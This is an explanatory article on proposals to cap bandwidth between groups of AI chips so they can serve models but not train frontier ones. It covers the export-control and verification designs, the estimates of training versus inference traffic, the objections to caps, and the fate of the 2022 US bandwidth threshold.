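# Limiting chip-to-chip bandwidth to keep AI chips out of large training runs

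## Why training needs more communication between chips than inference

A bandwidth cap limits how much data per second can cross a given boundary between AI chips. Several AI governance proposals would put such a cap around small groups of chips, so that each group could still run finished AI models but could not join thousands of others to train a large new one. The proposals rely on the fact that training requires more communication between chips than inference does. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine its output, and the chips that share this job exchange very large amounts of data throughout. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, and a small group of chips can do that for any one user without using chips outside the group.

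### The links between chips

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA; Google makes its own, called TPUs. The links that carry data between accelerators, together called the interconnect, differ greatly in speed. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scale-up links, which join a limited group of accelerators into something close to a single machine, from scale-out networks, which connect these groups across a data centre at lower and less predictable speeds.

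In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs now in full production, each GPU has 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth over NVLink, the company's scale-up link, for a total of 216 TB/s across the rack. Some sources, such as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, still give an earlier figure of 3.6 TB/s per GPU. For traffic that leaves the rack, each GPU has 0.45 TB/s, for a total of 32.4 TB/s. These figures add both directions together. The bandwidth out of the rack is thus about a seventh of the bandwidth inside it.

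*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the physical layout of the previous generation of this rack. NVLink connects every GPU to switches in the same rack. Separate network cards connect by optical cable to a back-end network, which links the racks to one another. A front-end network with its own switches handles the internet and stored data. A group of chips joined by fast links can extend beyond one rack. Google's Ironwood TPUs, for example, form scale-up groups of up to 9,216 chips. A cap therefore has to specify how many chips may share fast links, rather than use the edge of the rack as its boundary.

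### One training step

Training repeats the same step many times, and *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes that step phase by phase. In the forward pass, the model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), processes them through its layers, and predicts the next token at every position. The backward pass then works back through the layers from the prediction errors and computes a gradient for each parameter, a number that indicates how the error would change if that parameter changed. A large run processes roughly one to ten million tokens per step, far more than fits in memory at once, so the chips repeat both passes on smaller batches and add up the gradients. After the last batch, the training software updates the parameters and the next step begins.

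Training a large model on a single chip would take years or centuries. Xu and colleagues estimate that training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in 60 days takes about 18,500 NVIDIA H100 chips; Meta reported using more than 16,000. To use that many chips, developers run identical copies of the model in parallel and give each copy a different share of the training text. Each copy therefore computes different gradients, and if each applied only its own, the copies would no longer be identical. To prevent this, the copies combine their gradients before every update and all apply the same result, an exchange called gradient synchronisation.

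There is one gradient for every parameter, so the gradient exchange is about as large as the model. In a small example from Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs each hold a copy of a 128-million-parameter model. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens on its own, then joins one exchange of about 256 megabytes, at two bytes per gradient. The exchange happens once per step and grows in proportion to the model, so a model five thousand times larger would need an exchange of about 1.3 terabytes. In ordinary synchronous training, no copy can start its next step until the exchange is complete.

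### One inference request

When a user sends a prompt to a trained model, the model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill) and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache (decode). Neither stage changes the model's parameters.

Inference does not change the model, so its copies have nothing to reconcile. A provider with more customers starts more copies and divides the requests among them. Xu and colleagues write that the copies are generally independent and do not normally communicate while they produce tokens. The data that must pass in and out of the group of chips holding a copy is mostly text, which takes up very little space. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 17 bits can identify any token in Llama's vocabulary of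 128,000. At that size, a thousand-token answer takes about two kilobytes.

### Why a single copy still needs fast links

Inference on large models also needs some fast links, because the parameters don't fit on one chip. Llama 3.1 405B occupies 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Allowing for some unusable memory, Xu and colleagues calculate that holding the parameters takes at least 13 H100s. Meta serves the model on 16. Training needs more memory because it also stores gradients and the records used to update the parameters, which bring the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. The minimum is then 102 chips, and Meta used 128 for each copy of the model.

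Newer chips have more memory, but models have also grown. Kimi K3, an openly released model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. By the same arithmetic, one copy would need at least 25 Rubin GPUs for inference and 195 for training.

Chips that share a copy of a model exchange intermediate results within every layer. Xu and colleagues estimate that when eight chips split the layers of Llama 3.1 405B and process 8,192 tokens together, each chip needs 235 to 470 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of bandwidth. Many current models also divide some layers into "experts", spread over different chips, and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model of this kind, makes about 120 rounds of exchange per token, according to *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a May 2026 benchmark by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. In that benchmark, a 72-GPU rack delivered up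 to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as eight-GPU servers of the same generation. The links between those servers carried 50 GB/s per GPU, compared with 900 for NVLink. Exchanges between experts also slow training. At 50 GB/s, they can add hundreds or thousands of milliseconds to each iteration, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

A tight cap on these internal links would cripple inference along with training. Proposals therefore cap only the traffic between pods, which are small groups of chips joined by fast links, with only slow links allowed to chips outside the group. (NVIDIA uses "POD" differently, for a set of 40 racks with 1,152 GPUs.) A pod should be large enough to serve a big model efficiently but not much larger, because the cap doesn't restrict training that fits inside one pod. Scher and Thiergart use 128 chips as an example.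 Limiting pod size also hinders training of the very largest models in a second way. A training copy of Kimi K3 would not fit in a pod of 72 Rubin GPUs, so its internal exchanges, as well as its gradients, would have to cross the capped links.

### An estimate for a 671-billion-parameter model

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in chip-to-chip traffic between training and inference for DeepSeek-R1. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published the report in July 2026.

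At 16 bits (two bytes) per gradient, 671 billion gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. A pod that holds one copy of the model must send that much and receive the same amount in every step. With a step every 10 seconds, the traffic averages about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin round to 10¹¹. For inference, they assume a pod of 72 chips that processes 10,000 tokens per second per chip, at two bytes per token. That comes to 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s), or about 10⁶ bytes per second. Training therefore needs on the order of 100,000 times as much communication between pods as inference.

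Scher and Thiergart had made a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and the two are worth setting side by side.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | Llama 3.1 405B (Scher and Thiergart) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients per step | 1.34 TB | 0.81 TB |
| Time per step | 10 s | 6.2 s |
| Training traffic, each direction | 134 GB/s | 131 GB/s |
| Chips per pod | 72 | 128 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 10,000 | about 310 |
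| Inference traffic | 1.4 MB/s | 0.085 MB/s |
| Training traffic ÷ inference traffic | about 93,000 | about 1.5 million |

The two estimates use almost identical figures for training. They differ, at 93,000 and 1.5 million, almost entirely because they assume different inference speeds. The later estimate, 93,000, is more cautious because it assumes faster inference, which needs more bandwidth and so leaves a smaller gap between training and inference. Its assumed speed is also close to what good hardware now achieves. SemiAnalysis measured about 60 to 14,700 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1 on the 72-GPU rack, depending mainly on how many users shared the rack and how quickly each got an answer. Even the top speed would raise the pod's traffic to only 2.1 MB/s.

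Both calculations are rough and are presented as such. A larger batch makes each step longer, which lowers the average training traffic in proportion. Compressing the gradients also lowers it. But the estimates count each gradient as sent once and received once, and the common method of passing data around a ring of chips moves nearly twice that. Such errors might shift the ratio by a factor of two or ten, which matters little when the estimated ratio is 100,000.

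The assumption that only tokens leave the pod matters much more. Some providers run prefill and decode on separate pools of chips, because prefill strains the processors and decode strains the memory. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) gives DeepSeek and NVIDIA's Dynamo software as examples. These providers must send the KV cache, which is far larger than the text, from one pool to the other. For a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) puts the outgoing cache traffic at about 1.8 terabits per second, even with a design meant to keep that traffic low. Spread evenly over the chips, this is 1.6 GB/s for every 72 of them, roughly a thousand times the token traffic estimated above. Operators could avoid sending the cache between pods by keeping both stages inside one pod, and the estimate of 1.4 MB/s holds only if they do.

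### What a cap is meant to achieve

The purpose of a cap is to make large training runs too slow to be worthwhile while leaving inference as it was. The usual measure is the slowdown factor: how many times longer a run takes under the cap than on the same chips without it. If a step normally takes *t* seconds, and each pod must send and receive *G* bytes of gradients over a link that carries *B* bytes per second in each direction, then to a first approximation

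slowdown factor = (*t* + *G*/*B*) / *t*.

The formula assumes that the chips sit idle during the exchange. A Vera Rubin rack's network could move DeepSeek-R1's gradients in under a tenth of a second at its full rated speed, so the second term would be negligible. Over a link that could carry only the pod's 1.4 MB/s of tokens, the same exchange would take almost eleven days, and the chips would have to repeat it after every ten seconds of work.

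A much looser cap would be enough. Scher and Thiergart aim to slow training by a factor of about 100, which would stretch a 60-day run to more than sixteen years. By the formula, a cap of 1.4 GB/s would achieve that for DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary gradient synchronisation, and this is about a thousand times the bandwidth that token traffic needs. Proposals set the limit much lower than 1.4 GB/s for two reasons. Low-communication training methods synchronise far less often, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored outputs, consists largely of inference.

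## The case for a cap: the designs and their purposes

Bandwidth caps appeal to two groups for different reasons. Export-control specialists want a way to sell AI chips abroad without also selling the means to train frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time. People who study arms-control-style verification want governments to be able to check one another's data centres if they ever agree to stop training larger models. Export-control designs mostly build the cap into the hardware, because a seller rarely gets to inspect a chip after delivery, while verification designs mostly put it in the data centre's network, where inspectors can examine it.

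### An exemption from export controls

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, revised the rules and requested public comment on some questions. In section D.2, it asked for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in numbers large enough to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". Products with such a limit could be exempt from the controls on advanced chips (category 3A090) and on the computers that contain them (4A090).

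In the Bureau's example, a manufacturer would sell a set of accelerators, ordinary processors and network cards as one product. Up to 256 accelerators, say, could exchange data at full speed inside the set, but data could not travel between the set and anything outside it faster than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key would be stored in a tamperproof "root of trust", a protected circuit on the device. An accelerator from outside the set would have no valid signature, so the devices inside would not open a fast link to it.

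A cap in one direction is enough to obstruct gradient synchronisation, which needs traffic both ways. Under a 1 GB/s cap, a pod would need about 22 minutes to send DeepSeek-R1's gradients once, after perhaps ten seconds of computation. The Bureau left the choice of direction open. Capping only outgoing traffic would still let the buyer load a new model into the set at full speed.

The Bureau posed this as a question, not a rule, and asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, estimates of their cost and timeline, and evidence of demand for such products.

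Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, responded to the Commerce text about three months later with a paper whose subtitle repeats the wording of the Bureau's question. Later papers often credit the idea to RAND, however. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, for example, write that Kulp and colleagues introduced it in 2024 under the name Fixed Set. In a Fixed Set, a chip may communicate at high speed only with a pre-authorised group of other chips. Scher and Thiergart describe the manufacturer setting this restriction when it makes the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this predefined group from a looser design, in which the owner chooses which chips to connect, within an adjustable limit on their number or on the total bandwidth between them. The looser design would presumably suit an owner who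 has to replace failed chips or rearrange a data centre.

The argument for offering any exemption starts from the drawbacks of a ban. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) presents limits on chip-to-chip networking as a form of "compute cap", more targeted than denying a country the chips altogether. Sastry and colleagues argue that denial encourages smuggling and the use of larger numbers of weaker chips, and over time gives the excluded country a strong reason to build a supply chain that the United States cannot influence. A buyer who can get good chips for inference and modest research has less reason to do any of this.

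*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case. It argues that broad controls hurt American chip firms and alienate partner countries, and that smugglers already get around them. It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) and, where the rules require one, a current licence. The firmware could then enforce limits on what the owner does with the chip, such as a bandwidth cap. A cap set in firmware could be changed after the sale, unlike one that the manufacturer wires in permanently.

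Proposals to trade security features for easier exports have continued since the original request. CNAS (2024) recommended in December that the Commerce Department define a set of hardware features that would protect exported chips from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting some less trusted countries import more chips if the chips carry a "High Security" certificate, and it lists fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among the features that could help chips qualify.

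### Groups of chips that share a key

A signature shows which device is at the other end of a link. Encryption can also make the link useless to any device outside the group. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a family of designs that add a secure processor to each accelerator, could use encryption this way to maintain a fixed group. The processor is a general-purpose hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into chips or nearby equipment that enforces or verifies a rule about how the chips are used.

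The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets two requirements. Bypassing the processor's checks, even by sophisticated physical tampering, should make the chip permanently inoperable, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the series that includes Petrie and Aarne's report, divides the hardware into a Guarantee Processor, which applies the rules, and a Secure Enclosure, which protects it.

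To form a cluster, the processors on different chips authenticate one another and then carry out a group key agreement, which gives them all the same secret key without sending it over the network. They can then encrypt the traffic between their chips. A chip outside the group cannot read this traffic or send data that the members would accept. If the rule allows 128 chips, the processors complete the procedure for 128 and add no more. O'Gara and colleagues note that encrypted links of this kind could verify how an operator has configured a cluster and limit how many accelerators join it.

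A group key controls which chips can join a group, but it doesn't limit bandwidth. The group still needs an outside connection to serve users, and the cap has to apply to that connection. Either the secure processor or a separate network device could meter the traffic.

FlexHEG would serve both export controls and international agreements. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presents it chiefly as a tool for international governance. Several countries would set the rules together, and one possible rule is a limit on the size of training runs. The parties could raise that limit if they later agreed that larger runs were safe, whereas a Fixed Set would keep the group size its manufacturer chose.

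### Checking an agreement not to train

If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would want evidence that the other's data centres were complying, but neither would want to show the other its models or code. Operators could keep records of everything their chips do and let a verifier rerun samples, but this requires a data centre that both sides trust with the models and the data. Scher and Thiergart propose a bandwidth cap to avoid this requirement. If the network cannot carry the gradients for a large training run, the verifier has much less need to know what the chips are computing.

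One proposal presents its design as a version of the Fixed Set that operators could retrofit to existing chips. Pods of about 128 chips would keep their fast internal links. At the edge of each pod, network equipment with a physical switch would allow either ordinary speeds, such as 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or a very low speed, such as 1 megabit per second (Mb/s). Security cameras and random inspections would be used to check the switch's position and look for undeclared cables. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure around each pod, could block radio signals.

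The figure of 1 Mb/s, or 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s), comes from a calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and Thiergart assume that low-communication training could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. A pod would then need to send about 8 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. Their target is to slow the run roughly 100-fold. A link about 100 times slower than 13.1 MB/s would do that and still leave room for 85 KB/s of text inference traffic.

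This cap would be awkward even for an honest operator. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days, so the switch would have to allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The cap is also too low for current inference, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate of 1.4 MB/s is eleven times as high. Scher and Thiergart call their numbers illustrative and expect any real limit to change with the technology. The two estimates suggest that it would have to change often.

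Sarbakysh and Moskvin turn the idea into a protocol between a prover, which runs the chips and makes a claim about their use, and a verifier, which checks the claim. The prover and verifier first agree on a threshold for traffic between servers. The default is 1 to 10 Mb/s, and a prover can negotiate a higher threshold by showing that its inference needs more. The prover then installs the verifier's monitoring software, which records in a database how many bytes and packets each server sends and receives. The prover must also attest that the software covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the figures. Finally, the verifier checks that traffic between each pair of servers stayed below the threshold.

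In this basic form, the software measures traffic and raises an alert, though the same threshold could serve as a hard limit. The weakest form of attestation is the prover's word, while a stronger form uses security hardware in the servers to sign the reports cryptographically. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that companies could adopt the system voluntarily to build confidence, and that regulators could require it later.

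According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo's 2026 prototype limits bandwidth at the level of the tray, a shelf in a rack that holds a few accelerators. It uses data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. A DPU can meter traffic without relying on the server's operating system, which makes it harder for the server's owner to interfere. The prototype suggests that a cap can run on equipment that data centres already buy.

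### Lucid's traffic shaping

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) sets out the most detailed design. The company sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, and the design had not been built when the paper appeared. The design targets only models larger than those a data centre has permission to serve. Each pod is one rack of 72 GPUs, enough for a model with an assumed 6 trillion parameters. A traffic shaper, a network device that holds traffic to a set rate, sits on the rack's external connection.

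Lucid bases its cap on the heaviest legitimate use it can model. A pod that only read prompts would take in about 450,000 tokens per second, or 1.8 MB/s of text at four bytes per token. Encryption and web protocols might triple that, and image-heavy requests could raise it to 30–60 MB/s. Lucid therefore sets the cap at 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s, in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's figure. Loading a 6-terabyte model at this rate would take about 13 hours, so the operator might not need a switch for occasional full-speed transfers.

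Because this cap is so loose, Lucid's design relies on two other obstacles. The first is the memory limit that Kimi K3 would already hit in a 72-GPU pod. Lucid estimates that the data needed to train a 60-trillion-parameter model would fill 36 to 71 pods. The second is a router that sends each user request to a randomly chosen pod. Some low-communication methods split the model across pods, so each pod must send its results to the pod that holds the next section. Pods in Lucid's design cannot contact one another directly, and a router choosing among 100 pods would deliver a message to the intended one only 1% of the time. Auditors, not the operator, would control which pods each router serves.

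Because routing is random, a user's next message will probably reach a pod that has no record of the conversation, so the whole text has to be sent with each message. Lucid's cap allows for this extra traffic. The design also bars pods from using the internet. If a model needs a web search, the pod includes the request in its answer, a program outside the pod runs the search, and the result comes back as a new prompt.

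### What each side has to trust

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) divides enforcement into controls within the chip, using firmware or dedicated circuits, and controls in the facility around it. The choice between them largely determines who has to trust what.

| Design | Where the cap operates | Size of group | Cap | What the enforcing side relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
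| Bureau of Industry and Security | Devices within the product | Up to 256 accelerators | 1 GB/s in at least one direction | Secret keys in every device |
| FlexHEG | Processor attached to each chip | Adjustable | Adjustable | The processor, its enclosure and its keys |
| Scher and Thiergart | Network switch at the pod's edge | About 128 chips | 125 KB/s each way | Inspectors, cameras and the network equipment |
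| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Monitoring software on each server | One server | 125 KB/s to 1.25 MB/s | The prover's reports, unless hardware signs them |
| Lucid Computing | Traffic shaper and router | 72 GPUs | 125 MB/s each way | Jointly designed devices and physical security |

The loosest cap is 8,000 times the tightest. The proposals differ partly over what counts as normal inference, since Lucid provides for images and Scher and Thiergart calculate for text alone, and partly over how far low-communication training will advance. A tight cap guards against better training methods but may obstruct honest users. Loosening it to spare them means relying on other obstacles to large training runs.

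Controls within the chip suit exports because they would still work in a building that no inspector can enter. But the exporting government then depends on the secrets in every chip staying secure for years, while the chip is held by an owner who may want to extract them. The buyer also has to accept hardware with built-in controls that someone else designed. Controls in the network rely less on the chip and more on cooperation between the parties. The prover has to admit inspectors, and the verifier has to be sure that no undeclared link bypasses the network device.

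Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software requires the most trust from the verifier because it runs on the prover's own machines, and they say that a prover could falsify the results. For two sides that distrust each other, Lucid suggests that each could build a traffic shaper and that both could be installed on the same line. Data would have to pass through both devices, so either one could enforce the cap even if the other did not.

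### The claimed advantages

Proponents emphasize privacy most. A device that enforces a cap only has to count bytes, so the traffic can stay encrypted. The main alternative for checking inference, a network tap with recomputation, copies the data that enters and leaves a pod and reruns some of the computation on other chips to see whether the answers match. This requires somewhere to run the prover's model under conditions both sides accept. Lucid regards the security arrangements for this as the biggest obstacle to the method, and a cap avoids them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that traffic volumes could still reveal something about the models, and inspectors who walk through a data centre will learn about its hardware. But for a company whose most valuable secrets are its weights and code, this is a much smaller disclosure than recomputation involves.

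The network-based designs also use simple equipment. Traffic shapers are ordinary commercial products, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that deploying their software would take a couple of person-weeks. The parties can adjust a cap in network equipment without replacing any chips, or remove it if larger training runs later seem safe. Scher and Thiergart point out that a government that wanted to abandon the agreement could remove the cap just as easily. The chip-based designs are not as simple, because they need new hardware that resists tampering.

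Finally, a cap still permits smaller-scale work. In its request, Commerce explicitly envisages AI training "at a small or medium scale" inside the set, and Sastry and colleagues argue more generally that controls on computing power should exclude small-scale users. A university or start-up with one pod could train and adapt models as it liked.

How much training a permitted set of chips can do depends on how fast the chips are. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A set of 256 H100s, the leading chip of that year, would have needed about eight years to perform that many, under their assumptions about the chip. With the GB200 chips in Lucid's reference rack, 256 accelerators would need less than eight months, under Lucid's assumptions about their speed in low-precision training. As chips became faster,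 the permitted number would have to fall to keep training at the scale the Commerce Department had in mind in 2023.

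## The case against: building, enforcing and justifying a cap

A data centre can already buy network equipment that limits traffic, but no company makes an AI chip with a built-in bandwidth cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a literature review from the University of Chester, rates the readiness of 20 hardware-based ways to govern AI on a four-point scale and gives these two approaches very different ratings.

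| Rating | Technology readiness level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, but no working prototype |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product |

External limits on cluster size are rated "near-term", but limits built into chips are rated "speculative". Even an off-switch inside the chip is rated closer to ready ("requires R&D").

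One objection to a bandwidth cap is that nobody has built one. NVIDIA's H100 has fast links within a group of chips, but nothing in it enforces a low limit on traffic leaving the group. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate high-performance computing. He doubts that any limit would stay useful as training methods improve.

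A chip-level cap could also arrive too late, just as governments lose the leverage to impose it. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough to matter. If work had started in spring 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can require such features only while a few friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until somewhere between 2032 and 2036.

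Proponents can fairly answer that these ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and that Ansari took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed, as they do here. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites an estimate of less than a year of research for a Fixed Set enforced through network equipment, although it expects chip-level versions to take several years. The ratings also predate Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype by three months. Read literally, Ansari's scale might now put external caps at "currently deployable" because a working prototype exists, though it was tested on only four GPUs in two servers, far below the scale of a data centre. None of this helps the chip-level designs, so the objection is much more serious for an export exemption, which needs such chips, than for an agreement between governments that can inspect each other's networks.

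### The owner holds the hardware

A cap built into an exported chip would have to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari reports that Kulp and colleagues at RAND found that the H100's security features were designed for customers who share a cloud computer and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". They called for more research on whether hardware-enabled mechanisms can stay secure in an adversary's possession. Petrie and colleagues, who favour such mechanisms, concede that a high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve and that early versions of FlexHEG may have to compromise on it.

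How much this matters depends on the adversary. A company that wants to avoid fees or paperwork would mostly look for software flaws, which Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle deal with. Well-funded groups could attack some chips physically, and states have laboratories that can take a chip apart. But this work is slow, and Ansari thinks altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, even for a state. A large training cluster needs thousands of chips, so a few compromised ones would be of little use. A flaw or backdoor introduced during design or manufacture is more worrying, because every chip in the production run would have it.

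Ansari concludes that tampering should leave evidence, even if no design can make tampering impossible. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material. This approach suits a treaty with inspections but works poorly for exports, because a seller with no right to enter the buyer's data centre would never see the evidence.

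A more basic weakness of the software-only version is that it runs on the prover's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their implementation "trivially spoofable" for this reason, and write that an average developer, let alone a state, could falsify the results without much effort. Their monitor also covers only the main network card and the links inside each server, so a complete version would have to add every other network the servers use. They offer the prototype as a way to build confidence within one country, and say that developing more secure versions is critical.

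The remedy is to measure traffic on a device that the prover doesn't control, such as Amodo's network cards or the paired traffic shapers that Lucid suggests. Cameras and cable inspections, as in Scher and Thiergart's proposal, would then have to show that no link bypasses the device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds sealed enclosures to stop anyone rearranging the chips after the inspectors leave. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous, so the cameras and seals would have to cover the time between visits. That seems workable for a few large, declared sites but would be far harder if the chips were scattered across many small ones.

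Buyers may also refuse the hardware on political grounds. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist controls that give the few producing countries, above all the United States, power over their infrastructure. Ansari also reports that Petrie and colleagues think fully automatic compliance checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see them as violating their sovereignty. A permanent Fixed Set is less exposed to this complaint than most hardware controls because the buyer knows the limit at purchase and the seller cannot tighten it later in a dispute. A cap in updatable firmware lacks this advantage because it could be tightened after the sale.

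### Training methods keep improving

Even if the equipment works and nobody tampers with it, a cap depends on large training runs needing much more communication between chips than inference does, and the amount training needs is shrinking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* supports a global pause on the largest training runs, but it calls the long-term usefulness of bandwidth limits "increasingly questionable". It cites DeepMind research from 2025 in which training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required and produced comparable models. It also warns that an operator could divide a large run into parts that each obey the limit, and that a verifier would struggle to detect this. It recommends bandwidth limits only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation over time.

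This argument is weaker against tighter caps. By the formula for the slowdown factor, the Commerce Department's example of 1 GB/s would make ordinary training of DeepSeek-R1 about 135 times slower. If the chips had to exchange only a hundredth as much data, the run would take little more than twice as long as without a cap, a slowdown an exporter could hardly rely on. Scher and Thiergart chose their cap of 125 KB/s to allow for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic, and the DeepMind result accounts for only a hundredfold. Critics are right that a fixed cap will become less effective over time, but the tightest proposals leave a lot of room for further reductions in traffic.

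Milton Mueller makes a broader objection in a 2025 article that Ansari summarises. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that no government could regulate it as a whole without complete control over the world's networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and Ansari thinks the physical signs of frontier training could fade within a decade if such methods continue to scale.

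However, a cap is less ambitious than the kind of control Mueller describes. It would apply only to advanced accelerators, which come from a small number of factories. DeepSeek-R1 also has more than sixty times as many parameters as a 10-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues, Ansari's source for the start-ups' results, say it is unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. Mueller's objection would be decisive if ordinary internet connections became good enough for frontier training, because developers could then combine chips from many places that no agreement covers.

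Even a perfectly enforced cap could stop serving its purpose. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, so a single pod will eventually be able to train models that once took a large cluster. The parties could respond by shrinking the pods, but only to the size that inference on large models requires. Models can also gain abilities without large training runs. A finished model can perform better when it does more computation on each question, and developers can improve it further with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a particular purpose. Ansari warns that the line between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". A cap that remained effective for only five years might still be valuable to governments that wanted those years to prepare, but it would be a bad foundation for a permanent regime.

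### The export threshold of 2022

The United States has already used a bandwidth threshold on a large scale, and critics can point to how quickly it failed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted AI chips that met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting all its links in both directions but excluding memory. It also had to reach a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches that score.

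The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing the links and keeping the processor. NVIDIA confirmed a month later that it was offering such a chip, the A800. Its chip-to-chip rate was 400 GB/s, down from 600 on the A100 it replaced, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). NVIDIA said nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, called the slower links a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

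The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* cites a report that NVIDIA had cut the interconnect bandwidth by about half, although the company would not disclose the exact differences. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the chip. DeepSeek later used H800s to train V3, the model from which it developed R1.

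In October 2023, a year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth threshold. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) says that the new rule "removes 'interconnect bandwidth' as a parameter", and cites public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. According to the rule, the Bureau had learned that some chips outside the original controls offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. (One reply to a commenter in the rule says that the Bureau kept the bandwidth test, but the new control text does not include it.) A processing score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a data-centre chip, whatever its bandwidth. The Bureau also added a performance-density test to stop buyers from getting around the rule with larger numbers of smaller chips.

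Interconnect bandwidth returned to export policy in a limited way. In April 2025 NVIDIA disclosed that the US government would require a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 rule, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The requirement again used bandwidth to determine which chips needed a licence, and did not set a boundary between groups of chips.

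NVIDIA openly and legally designed a product just outside the rule, which is good evidence of how manufacturers respond to a threshold. Lawmakers should expect the same response to any cap that leaves room for it. The definition also caused trouble, and one commenter asked the Bureau to explain how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. A rule for pods would also need to define the pod's boundary carefully.

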